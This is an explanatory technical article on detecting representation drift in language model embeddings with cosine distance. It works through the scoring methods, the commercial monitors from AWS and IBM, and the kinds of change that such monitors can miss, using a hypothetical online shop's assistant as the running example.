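# Cosine-distance drift detection in language model representations

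## What is representation drift, and what does cosine distance measure?

A language model converts each word or word fragment in a text into a representation, which is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) with typically several hundred to several thousand entries. Texts with similar content tend to have similar representations. Representation drift is a change in these vectors over time, which happens when people start sending different texts or somebody alters the model. Companies that run language models measure drift to notice either change early. They usually use cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors.

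Suppose an online shop has built a customer-service assistant on a language model to answer questions about orders and refunds. The shop's engineers tested it in March and were satisfied. They now want to know whether customers are asking different kinds of questions and whether the assistant itself has changed since then.

### From text to vectors

The model first splits a message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts with a vector that encodes the token and its position, and each layer then updates that vector using the vectors of other tokens. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) writes the vector of token *n* at layer *l* as x with the indices *n* and *l*, and calls it a hidden state. It is also commonly called an activation. A 20-token message in a 24-layer model yields 500 activations, counting the starting vectors.

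Messages differ in length, so comparing them requires reducing each message's token vectors to a single vector, a step called pooling. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looks for environmental, social and governance themes in text, describes three common methods. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's vector. In a generative model, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so only the final one can summarise the whole message. Mean pooling averages all the token vectors, which dilutes anything that shows up in only a few of them. In monitoring, for example, if customers start adding one angry sentence to otherwise ordinary long messages, mean pooling will shrink the trace of it. Max pooling takes the largest value that any token has for each entry of the vector. It preserves a brief strong signal but is more sensitive to outliers. In the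 study's tests, last-token pooling did best on the environmental task and max pooling did best on the other two, so no single method is a safe default.

The shop may have no access to activations, because many companies rent a model through a provider's interface and see only the text that goes in and comes out. They can pass that text to a separate encoder, a model that outputs one vector, called an embedding, for each text. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines an embedding as a fixed-size vector for a text of any length. Google's EmbeddingGemma, a small encoder with 308 million parameters, runs the text through 24 layers, averages the token vectors, expands the average to 3,072 numbers and reduces the result to 768, whether the text is a two-word message or a two-page complaint (Schechter Vera, Dua and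 colleagues, 2025, *EmbeddingGemma*).

The encoder's vectors describe the customers' messages and contain no information about the assistant's internal workings. If the provider replaces the assistant's model, the embeddings of the incoming messages do not change.

### Input drift and model drift

Input drift is a change in the texts that reach an unchanged model. Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, express it as a change in P(x), the probability of receiving each possible text x. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, give the example of a new topic in customer chats. Our shop might start selling garden furniture and receive many messages about missing screws. To measure this drift, the engineers need one sample of messages from an earlier period and one from now. The samples are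 unmatched because different customers wrote them and no message in one corresponds to a message in the other, so the engineers can only compare the samples as wholes.

Model drift is a change in how the model represents the same text, for example after fine-tuning (further training on new material). *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a paper on safety classifiers that take embeddings as their input, states the assumption that most such systems make. If f with the index *t* is the function by which version *t* of a model turns a text into an embedding, the builders assume that

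$$f_{t}(x) \approx f_{t+1}(x)$$

for every text x. Checking this takes a fixed set of texts that the engineers run through both versions, so that each text has an old vector and a new one. Fresh customer messages will not do, because a difference could then come from the customers or from the model.

Providers appear to change models without announcing it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models to paying users. They recorded the log probabilities that each model assigned to its first output token and found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. Nobody has confirmed any of them. Two of the providers the team contacted did not reply, and two others declined to share details. The study used no embeddings, so it provides evidence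 about how often served models change but little about whether cosine distance would have detected the changes. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025), researchers repeatedly asked models the same questions. GPT-4o's answers shifted abruptly around October 2, 2024, when OpenAI moved the model to a newer checkpoint. Another abrupt shift, on September 24, has no clear explanation.

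Measuring drift requires text that is identical to the letter each time. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. Each day's two runs used identical prompts, but the order of the items changed from day to day. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, which Vasilyev attributes mostly to the reordering. An engineer who overlooked the reordering could have mistaken its effect for overnight drift. Three real changes in the services also moved the scores during the month, with little or no sign of them in the chat interface.

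The same prompt gives slightly different numbers from one request to the next. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the other requests that a server processes in the same batch and to differences between machines. A comparison of two versions therefore needs a baseline, which is the distance between two runs of the same version.

When the shop upgrades its encoder, input drift becomes hard to tell apart from model drift. Embeddings of March messages from the old encoder will differ from embeddings of June messages from the new one, even if customers wrote about the same things. The shop can remove this effect by embedding the March messages again with the new encoder, but only if it kept the texts.

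### Why watch vectors at all?

The engineers mainly want to know whether the assistant gives good answers. But a customer who got a wrong answer may complain a week later, return the goods without explanation, or never come back. Gupta and colleagues point out that immediate user feedback or human judgment is often not feasible, and that a shift in the inputs can then serve as an early warning. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, list similar cases from other industries. A bank may learn of a fraud only from a later chargeback, and of a loan default months after it lent the money.

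*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tests how delays in learning the true outcomes affect drift detection. It simulates a classifier for mental-health outcomes that handles 300 cases a day and gradually gets worse. A detector with instant access to the true outcomes fires soon after the decline begins. A one-week delay makes the outcomes arrive four simulation steps late, a one-month delay 18 steps and a one-year delay 219. With delays that are realistic for mental health, the detector never fires before the simulation ends. None of the input monitors gave a reliable signal either, even though precision, the share of the classifier's positive verdicts that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

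Performance can fall without visible input drift. Suppose the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the assistant. Customers ask the same questions and their messages have the same embeddings, but the assistant's answers about refunds are now wrong. Leest and colleagues call this concept drift, the standard term for a change in the relation between input and correct output.

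Harmless drift is also common. Chang and colleagues trained classifiers on one kind of text and tested them on others. Although the texts plainly differed, accuracy fell on average by only 1.04 percentage points between product categories in Amazon reviews, 0.20 points when the classifiers were tested on reviews from later years, and 1.83 points between genres in a test of logical inference. In many cases accuracy rose, for instance when a model trained on fiction was tested on government documents. *DriftGuard* (2026) makes the same point about toxicity moderation, where a statistically detectable shift need not make moderation less safe. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) design their monitor not to raise an alarm when the inputs change but performance holds up.

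An alarm also doesn't show what caused the drift. Gupta and colleagues describe a monitor, based on clusters of embeddings, that watched search queries on a design platform. Drift rose in the fifth week and stayed up. Most of it came from one cluster of queries that were gibberish or not in English, and the cause was a change in how the company's own data pipeline handled such queries. Leest and colleagues simulated a music service whose records show less user activity, either because users have lost interest or because a faulty database join has filled the records with zeros. They estimated the accuracy of a model that predicts cancellations (its F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1) on the assumption that the users had changed. The estimate was off by 0.01 when that was true, but by 0.16 when the join was to blame. In the second case, assuming that nothing had happened gave a smaller error,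 0.09. Their data are tables rather than text, but the shop's engineers face the same ambiguity, so they have reason to read the messages after an alarm before deciding whether to retrain anything.

Operators who can get a few human labels can monitor performance rather than changes in the inputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that supplements those labels with another language model's guesses and raises an alarm when performance drops. This is closer to what the shop wants to know, but it costs more than comparing vectors.

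### Cosine distance

For two vectors **a** and **b**, cosine distance is

$$d(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding entries. The denominator is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The fraction equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors and is called cosine similarity.

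For **a** = (3, 4) and **b** = (4, 3), the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, since 9 + 16 = 25. The cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, so the cosine distance is 0.04. The angle between the vectors is about 16 degrees.

Doubling **a** to (6, 8) doubles the dot product to 48 and the length of **a** to 10. The cosine is still 48/50 = 0.96, so the cosine distance is still 0.04. The straight-line distance, however, grows from about 1.4 to about 5.4.

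Cosine distance ranges from 0 to 2. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and 2 for opposite vectors. The distance is not proportional to the angle. Small angles give very small distances, and doubling the angle in the example from 16 to about 33 degrees roughly quadruples the distance, from 0.04 to about 0.16. The same distance can also mean different things in different models, because in some models nearly all vectors point in similar directions, so even unrelated texts are a small distance apart.

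Comparing encoder outputs by angle makes sense because training shapes those angles to track relatedness. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual training method, contrastive learning, in which the encoder receives pairs of related texts along with unrelated ones, and training raises the similarity of the related pairs and lowers that of the rest. The similarity measure is normally the cosine or the plain dot product, and EmbeddingGemma uses the cosine. The case for comparing activations from inside a generative model by angle alone is weaker, because that model was trained to predict the next token.

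### Samples, tests and neighbours

The embeddings of the trusted March messages are the shop's reference sample, and those of this week's messages are the current sample. Evidently AI's *Monitoring embeddings drift*, a lesson for practitioners, uses the same terms. The engineers reduce the cosine distances between the samples to a single score, which they can calculate in several ways.

The score will never be zero, because even two random halves of the March messages differ a little. A two-sample test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce if both samples came from the same distribution. Chauvin and colleagues use a permutation test, which works equally well with embeddings. The engineers pool the March messages with this week's, split the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recompute the score, repeating the split a thousand times. If only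 eight of the random splits score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 0.008. If the engineers had set a threshold of, say, 0.05 beforehand, they conclude that the messages have changed.

They could also fix a threshold, a score above which the monitor raises an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues set theirs by drawing many samples from trusted data, computing the score for each, and taking a high quantile of those scores. If the threshold is the 95th percentile, the monitor will still raise an alarm in about one of every twenty weeks when nothing has changed. For a shop that checks weekly, this false alarm rate means two or three false alarms a year.

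Power is how often the monitor raises an alarm when there is real drift. It depends on the size of the change and the size of the samples. A test that reliably detects garden furniture when it appears in a third of the messages may almost never detect it when it appears in one out of a hundred. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also reduces power. In their field study, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the score rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum, so they could easily have missed smaller changes.

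A vector's nearest neighbours are the *k* vectors closest to it, where the user chooses *k*. With *k* = 5, the neighbours of "my parcel never came" in the shop's archive would probably be five other complaints about late deliveries. The engineers can rank the vectors by cosine distance, and straight-line distance gives the same order if the vectors are scaled to length 1. They can then check whether a message's neighbours come mostly from March or from this week, or whether the same five remain after a model update.

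## How does a cosine drift monitor work?

A cosine drift monitor runs on a schedule. Each time, it collects the texts from the latest hour, day or week (the window), turns them into vectors, computes a cosine score against the reference sample, and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Engineers make most of the important choices before the first run.

### Setting up the monitor

The shop's engineers first choose which text to monitor. To detect input drift, they should embed only the customer's message, without the standing instructions that the shop's software puts before it. Suppose those instructions take up 500 tokens and the message 20, and the engineers average a generative model's activation vectors over all 520. In such a model, each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the 500 instruction vectors are identical for every customer, and all messages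 end up with nearly the same average. The engineers can also monitor the assistant's replies, or the documents the assistant retrieves before answering.

Next the team chooses an encoder, or a layer of the model itself. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe a text monitor on SageMaker, Amazon's platform for training and hosting models. It averages token vectors from BERT, an early and widely used encoder, into one vector per text. *Detect NLP data drift using custom Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, a tutorial from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, contains the code. According to the tutorial's text, the vectors come from the last two of BERT's 12 layers, but the code uses only the second-to-last. The code also pads every sentence to 64 tokens and averages over all of them. One of the test sentences, "Thanks so much for driving me home", fills about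 nine positions, so most of its vector comes from padding. Chang and colleagues average over the last two layers of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The team must use the same method for the reference sample and every later window, because changing the layer or padding length would by itself change the score.

The next step is to choose a reference sample. The SageMaker monitor uses the texts its owner trained the model on. Our shop rents its model and has no training texts, so it uses the March messages. IBM's watsonx.governance, a product for overseeing AI systems, can also build its baseline from logged traffic. Comparing live traffic with training texts shows how far it is from the material the model learned from, while a baseline of logged traffic shows only how far it has moved since logging began and can't reveal a mismatch with the training texts that was there from the start.

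The window has to hold enough messages for their average to be stable. The SageMaker monitor runs every hour, which suits a busy service. A shop with 300 messages a day would get about a dozen an hour, and the average of a dozen vectors varies a lot by chance, so a weekly window makes more sense.

The threshold is the hardest choice. Nigenda and colleagues say users can tune a test on means intuitively, partly because a difference between two means is easier to understand than cosine similarity. The quantile method of Nguyen and colleagues works here if the engineers apply it to March messages held out of the reference sample. An hourly monitor needs a stricter threshold than a weekly one because it has far more chances to raise a false alarm.

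### Four scores

The reference sample has vectors **r**₁, …, **r**ₙ, the current sample has vectors **c**₁, …, **c**ₘ, and *d* is cosine distance.

Centroid distance compares the two average vectors:

$$D_{\text{centroid}} = d(\bar{\mathbf r},\bar{\mathbf c}),\qquad \bar{\mathbf r}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf r_i,\qquad \bar{\mathbf c}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf c_j$$

A cosine drift monitor needs two samples of embeddings from the same encoder, but the items in them don't have to be paired. It averages each sample and measures the cosine distance between the two averages, so the shop has to keep only one vector from March. Evidently AI teaches this method in its monitoring course. In a separate comparison of drift detectors, the company also averaged the embeddings but measured the straight-line distance between the averages, with cosine as an alternative.

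Plain averaging gives long vectors more influence. The average of (10, 0) and (0, 5) is (5, 2.5), which points much closer to the first vector than to the second. Engineers who care only about direction can scale all vectors to length 1 before averaging them.

Mean pairwise distance compares every reference vector with every current one:

$$D_{\text{pairwise}} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d(\mathbf r_i,\mathbf c_j)$$

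The mean pairwise distance also needs two unmatched samples, but its values are harder to interpret. The centroids of two large random halves of the March messages lie almost in the same direction, so their centroid distance is close to 0. The mean pairwise distance between the same two halves might be 0.4, because a message about a parcel differs from a message about an invoice in any month. The engineers therefore have to compare this week's mean pairwise distance with the one between the two halves of March.

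Chang and colleagues also use mean pairwise distance to detect whether a single word's meaning has changed. Their example is "sick", which can mean ill or very cool. They collect the vectors that RoBERTa produces for the word in two sets of texts and average the cosine distances between the two sets of vectors. To score a whole text, they average these results over the text's content words, such as nouns and verbs. Because each word is compared only with other occurrences of itself, differences in vocabulary and sentence structure have less effect on the score. At the shop, "return" might drift if customers stopped writing about sending goods back and started asking when a sold-out product will return.

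The engineers can also score each new message **x** by itself. They can measure its distance to the reference centroid, or its distance to the closest of *k* example messages **e**₁, …, **e**ₖ that they have picked by hand:

$$d(\mathbf x,\bar{\mathbf r})\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{1\le j\le k} d(\mathbf x,\mathbf e_j)$$

When the examples cover separate topics, comparing a message with its closest example works better than averaging over all of them. A refund request should be near the refund example but need not be near the one about broken lamps. Scoring messages individually lets the engineers read the ones farthest from the March data after an alarm. Hand-picked examples need no large reference sample, but someone has to choose them well, and a legitimate topic that nobody thought of will look like drift.

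Paired distance, the score for model drift, averages the distances between the old and new vectors of *p* fixed prompts x₁, …, xₚ:

$$D_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} d\big(f_t(x_i),\,f_{t+1}(x_i)\big)$$

The shop needs the old version's vectors for the same prompts, or continued access to the old version. The two versions' vectors must also share a coordinate system. A fine-tuned model usually stays close enough to its parent for the comparison to make sense. Two encoders from different companies have unrelated coordinates, so a cosine between their vectors is meaningless even if both vectors have 768 entries.

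A recent variant embeds a model's answers rather than its prompts. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, had Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, revise its answers to programming, mathematics and factual questions over as many as 20 cycles. They wanted to know whether the answers wandered off as they improved. For each question they embed the first answer and the current one as **e**₀ and **e**ₜ and compute

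$$\Delta_{\text{semantic}} = \frac{1-\cos(\mathbf e_0,\mathbf e_t)}{2}$$

Dividing the cosine distance by two puts the score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for vectors at right angles. The two vectors come from different texts, so the score measures how far the answer has moved, not whether the model's representation of a fixed text has changed. Sahoo and colleagues always compare with the first answer rather than the previous one, so a long series of small changes shows up in the score even though each step might look harmless.

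Sahoo and colleagues use the cosine score as one of four parts of their Goal Drift Index. It has a weight of 0.38, while changes in vocabulary have 0.12, changes in format 0.21, and changes in the distribution of recent answers 0.29. The alarm threshold is 0.44, so the cosine part can never trigger an alarm alone. Even two opposite vectors would add only 0.38 to the index, and two vectors at right angles would add 0.19. The calibration behind these figures may be unreliable, since Sahoo and colleagues describe it once as covering six tasks and once as covering 18. They also report in one place that 27.5% of the tasks converged and in another that 91.5% did.

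### One dot product instead of all pairs

Chang and colleagues show that a monitor can calculate mean pairwise distance without calculating the distance between every pair of messages. With 10,000 messages from March and 2,000 from this week, this avoids 20 million distance calculations.

The cosine of two vectors is the dot product of the same vectors scaled to length 1. Write a hat over a vector for its scaled version, so that **r̂**ᵢ is **r**ᵢ divided by its length. The mean pairwise cosine similarity is then

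$$\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat{\mathbf r}_i\cdot\hat{\mathbf c}_j$$

Dot products distribute over addition, just as 3 × 2 + 3 × 5 equals 3 × (2 + 5). For any one reference vector, the dot products with all the current vectors therefore add up to a single dot product with their sum:

$$\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{\mathbf r}_i\cdot\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat{\mathbf c}_j\Big)$$

The sum in brackets is the same for every *i*, so the reference vectors can be added up too. Dividing each sum by the size of its sample gives

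$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{\mathbf r}_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat{\mathbf c}_j\Big)$$

The mean pairwise cosine distance between two sets of representations is exactly one minus the dot product of the sets' average vectors, where each vector is scaled to unit length before averaging.

The mean pairwise cosine distance between two samples equals 1 minus the dot product of their average unit vectors. For example, suppose the reference vectors are (3, 4) and (4, 3), and the current vectors are (10, 0) and (0, 5). Scaled to length 1, the reference vectors become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the current vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1). The four cosines between reference and current vectors are 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.7. The average unit vectors are (0.7, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5), and their dot product is 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7. Both calculations give a mean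 pairwise distance of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

In this example the two average unit vectors point in exactly the same direction, so the centroid distance between them is 0. The mean pairwise distance is larger because it also depends on the lengths of the averages:

$$\text{mean pairwise similarity} = \lVert\mathbf a\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf b\rVert\cos(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)$$

where **a** and **b** are the average unit vectors. An average of unit vectors gets shorter as the vectors spread out. Here the lengths are about 0.99 and 0.71, and their product is 0.7. Mean pairwise distance thus mixes the direction in which a sample points with how scattered it is. Any change that leaves the average unit vector where it was leaves the score where it was, too.

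The identity also covers a single new message, which is a current sample of size one. Its mean cosine similarity to all the March messages is the dot product of its unit vector with the average of the March unit vectors. This dot product equals the length of that average times the message's cosine similarity to it. The length is the same for every message, so ranking messages by their mean cosine distance to all the March messages gives the same order as ranking them by their cosine distance to the average.

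The shortcut saves storage and computing time. If each vector has 768 four-byte entries, the 10,000 March vectors take up about 31 megabytes and their average about 3 kilobytes. The saving in computing time matters less at this size because, by a rough count, running a small encoder such as EmbeddingGemma on a few dozen short messages takes more arithmetic than comparing all 20 million pairs of finished vectors. With a training set of 100 million texts, however, there would be 200 billion pairs and about 300 gigabytes of vectors, and the shortcut would be hard to do without.

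The scores compare as follows if the shop picks 20 example messages for the single-message score and 200 fixed prompts for the paired score. The compute figures leave out the encoder, which has to process this week's 2,000 messages for every score except paired distance. For paired distance, the new version of the model has to process the 200 prompts.

| Score | Vectors kept from March | Cosines or dot products this week |
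|---|---:|---:|
| Centroid distance | 1 | 1 |
| Mean pairwise distance, over all pairs | 10,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Mean pairwise distance, from the averages | 1 | 1 |
| Each message to the March centroid | 1 | 2,000 |
| Each message to 20 chosen examples | 20 | 40,000 |
| Paired distance on 200 fixed prompts | 200 | 200 |

An average is also easy to maintain. For simple statistics such as a mean, Nigenda and colleagues store a running sum and a count for each hour and each machine, and merge them when a user wants a figure for a longer period. The shop could do the same for the average unit vector by keeping one summed vector and one count per hour, then combining them into a daily or monthly average.

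The shop still has good reasons to keep the individual vectors. The shortcut works only for averages, and the shop can't recover the closest example, a percentile or the share of outliers from an average. The permutation test from the previous section also needs the individual vectors, because it reshuffles them between the two samples. The shortcut makes that test faster, since each reshuffle then takes two new averages instead of another 20 million comparisons.

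### Two commercial monitors

The SageMaker text monitor uses the mean pairwise score. The platform records the texts sent to the deployed model. Every hour, a job embeds the new texts and computes each one's average cosine similarity to all the stored training embeddings. It then combines these scores over the window, for example by averaging them. If the combined score falls below the threshold, the customer gets an alert and can retrain the model.

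If the job averages over the window, its score is exactly the mean pairwise similarity, so the identity applies. The code in the AWS tutorial loops through the entire baseline for every sentence, although one stored vector would give the same scores.

Another difference is that Nigenda and colleagues apply the threshold to the whole window, while the tutorial applies it to each sentence and its report lists the sentences that cross it. One bizarre message among 200 barely moves an hourly average but appears in the report. A slight shift in all 200 can push the average across a tight threshold even if no single message stands out.

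In the tutorial's demonstration, the baseline consists of example sentences from linguistics publications, and the threshold is a similarity of 0.5. Three everyday sentences of thanks and greeting score between 0.35 and 0.38, so the monitor reports all three as drift. They may well be unlike the baseline, but the demonstration cannot establish this because AWS gives no scores for the baseline sentences themselves, which could also fall below 0.5. By the identity, the average score of the baseline sentences against their own baseline is the squared length of their average unit vector. If that length is below about 0.71, the average baseline score is also under 0.5. If the length is below 0.5, every possible sentence scores under the threshold.

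Model Monitor never had built-in text monitoring, so customers had to package their own analysis code. Nigenda and colleagues report that only one in three did. AWS closed the product to new customers on July 30, 2026. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*, existing customers can keep using it, but Amazon plans no new features. Amazon recommends open-source replacements, several of which use Evidently AI's software. The replacements test numerical features one at a time or, for language models, grade the answers for qualities such as safety and relevance. Amazon's guide to them mentions no cosine monitor for embeddings.

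IBM's watsonx.governance combines cosine distance with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a vector into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. According to IBM's *Embedding drift evaluation metric* (2025), the customer supplies the embeddings, and the software builds an autoencoder for those in the baseline. A network trained this way tends to rebuild familiar vectors well and unfamiliar ones badly. The software then computes cosine and Euclidean distances on the network's output. IBM does not specify which vectors the software compares, but the usual choice is each embedding and its reconstruction. The software sets a cut-off from the distribution of these distances, and the drift score is the percentage of new records beyond it.

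Suppose the shop used this method and set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of the March distances (IBM does not publish the real figure). In a week without drift, about 1% of messages would count as outliers. If 3% of the messages were about garden furniture and the network rebuilt all of them badly, the score would rise to about 4%. Because the score is the share of messages that are outliers, ordinary messages cannot cancel them out as they can in an average. The method detects a new topic only if the network rebuilds those messages badly, and some autoencoders rebuild unfamiliar inputs quite well.

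Using both distances makes sense because Euclidean (straight-line) distance also reflects errors in length, which cosine distance ignores. Euclidean distance adds no information when both vectors have length 1, because its square is then always twice the cosine distance.

The customer sets another threshold, between 0 and 1, for the drift score. IBM's *Configuring drift v2 evaluations* also requires a minimum number of records per evaluation, which guards against alarms based on only a few messages. The embedding metric covers only generative AI applications and English text. Its current status is a little unclear because IBM's *Evaluation metrics* includes embedding drift in the table of supported metrics but omits it from the descriptions below. Prospective users may need to check that the installed version still offers it.

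## Which changes can a cosine monitor miss?

Mean pairwise distance depends only on the dot product of the two samples' average unit vectors, by the identity from Chang and colleagues. Customers can therefore start sending quite different messages without changing the score. Centroid distance also depends only on these averages if the engineers scale the vectors to length 1 before averaging. All vectors below have length 1, except in the part on vector length.

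Mean pairwise distance also misses most shifts in the average. Let **a** be the average of the unit vectors for March and **b** the average for this week. The score depends on **a** and **b** only through their dot product, which depends on how far **b** extends in the direction of **a**, so a shift of **b** at right angles to **a** leaves the score unchanged. With 768 entries per vector, 767 of the 768 independent directions are at right angles to **a**. Centroid distance responds to these shifts, but very weakly when they are small.

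### Two topics replace two others

Suppose half of the shop's March messages were about refunds, with the vector (0.866, 0.5, 0), and half were about deliveries, with (0.866, −0.5, 0). This week, half are about gift cards, with (0.866, 0, 0.5), and half are about garden furniture, with (0.866, 0, −0.5). Real embeddings spread a topic over many entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

The average vector is (0.866, 0, 0) in both periods, so the centroid distance is 0. Every March vector has a cosine of 0.866 × 0.866 = 0.75 with every current one, so the mean pairwise similarity is 0.75. Comparing March with itself gives the same mean, because two messages on the same topic have a cosine of 1 and two on different topics have 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which average to 0.75. Both scores are therefore the same as if nothing had changed, although every current vector is 41 degrees from the nearest March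 vector.

Measuring each message's distance to the March centroid misses the change, because old and new messages are all 30 degrees from it, a distance of 0.134. Measuring the distance to the closest hand-picked example detects the change. If the engineers chose one refund message and one delivery message, that distance rises from 0 to 0.25. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2026) proposes a similar method that compares each vector with its closest counterpart in the other period. A later section covers such tests.

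If an encoder update had moved the shop's fixed refund and delivery prompts to the two new positions, each prompt's vector would have turned by 41 degrees and the paired distance would be 0.25. If only the customers changed, the fixed prompts' vectors stay the same and the paired distance is 0.

Averages are unlikely to match exactly by accident, but someone can construct a match. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, made windows of 200 text embeddings less diverse, then restored each window's original mean and covariance (how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together). A detector that compared covariances did little better than chance. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random altered window above a random unaltered one, was between 0.54 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Kaleche did not test a cosine score, but restoring the mean also restores the centroid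 distance. The experiment changed the vectors directly, so it doesn't show that anyone could write messages with those embeddings.

Recording the covariance as well as the mean would solve the shop's problem, because the March vectors vary in their second entry and the current ones in their third, but it would require storing about 295,000 numbers instead of 768. Some changes would still go undetected. A detector based on kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation comes from outlying points, caught all of Kaleche's altered windows with an AUC of 1.00. But Kaleche also describes a ring of points with the same mean, covariance and kurtosis as a filled disc. When an optimiser altered the embeddings to match the mean, covariance, kurtosis and nearest-neighbour distances all at once, the AUCs of the detectors based on the last three fell to between 0.61 and 0.64.

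### Subtracting the scatter within each sample

An engineer may want to correct mean pairwise distance for the scatter within each sample. The natural correction doubles the mean distance between the samples and subtracts the mean distance within each:

$$E = 2\,\overline{d(\mathbf r,\mathbf c)}-\overline{d(\mathbf r,\mathbf r')}-\overline{d(\mathbf c,\mathbf c')}$$

The bars stand for averages over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself. By the identity, the three averages are 1 − **a**·**b**, 1 − **a**·**a** and 1 − **b**·**b**. Substituting them gives

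$$E = 2(1-\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b)-(1-\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf a)-(1-\mathbf b\cdot\mathbf b)=\lVert\mathbf a-\mathbf b\rVert^2$$

The corrected score is the squared straight-line distance between the two average unit vectors. It improves on the uncorrected score because it is zero when the averages agree and responds to a shift in any direction. But it still depends only on the averages, so it misses any change that leaves them the same. In the example with four topics, it is 2 × 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

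Statisticians call this construction the energy distance and normally build it from unsquared straight-line distances. *From Kinetic Theory to AI* (2025) points out that with squared distances it reduces to a distance between the two means. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance, so a score built from it also compares only the means. With unsquared distances, the score is zero only if the two distributions are identical, a property that *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) derives from a more general condition on distance measures.

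So the engineers could double each cosine distance and take its square root before averaging. In the example, the distance between any March vector and any current one becomes √0.5, or 0.707. Within each period, two messages on the same topic are 0 apart and two on different topics are 1 apart, which averages 0.5. The energy distance is then 2 × 0.707 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.414, so the change is visible. But the shortcut with the averages no longer works once the square root is taken, so the shop has to keep all its March vectors and compare every pair.

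The square root also doesn't make the test equally good at detecting every change. Langmore (2025), in *Moment Expansions of the Energy Distance*, shows that for two similar distributions, the energy distance is more sensitive to differences in means than in covariances, in any number of dimensions. The review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) cites a result by Chakraborty and Zhang that in high dimensions the ordinary energy distance detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. The four-topic example has equal means and equal total variance, so a version with hundreds of dimensions could be much harder to detect than the three-dimensional one.

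### Messages that spread out, bunch up or disappear

Now suppose the March vectors are the same as before, 30 degrees either side of the first axis, but this week's are 60 degrees either side, at (0.5, 0.866, 0) and (0.5, −0.866, 0). The averages, (0.866, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0), point the same way, so the centroid distance is 0 even though the messages have become far more varied.

Mean pairwise similarity falls from 0.75 to 0.866 × 0.5 = 0.433, the product of the two averages' lengths. The distance from each message to the March centroid also rises from 0.134 to 0.5, and the distance to the closest March example rises from 0 to 0.134. If these were fixed texts and a model update had moved their representations outwards by 30 degrees, the paired distance would be 0.134.

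If the change runs the other way, from 60 degrees to 30, the mean pairwise distance drops from 0.75 to 0.567. Most monitors raise an alarm only when the distance rises, so they would miss this change. It could happen at a shop if a failed delivery run led most customers to send nearly the same complaint, and that complaint was close to the average message. Engineers can catch it by setting a lower limit on the distance as well as an upper one.

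Mean pairwise distance can miss the loss of an entire topic. In the earlier example, the March messages were about refunds and deliveries. If everybody asks about refunds this week, each current vector has a cosine of 1 with the March refund messages and 0.5 with the March delivery messages, so the mean cosine is still 0.75. It would be 0.75 for any mixture of the two topics. Each message's distances to the March centroid and to the closest March example don't change either, because the remaining messages are individually ordinary. The distance between the March and current centroids does reveal the change, rising from 0 to 0.134.

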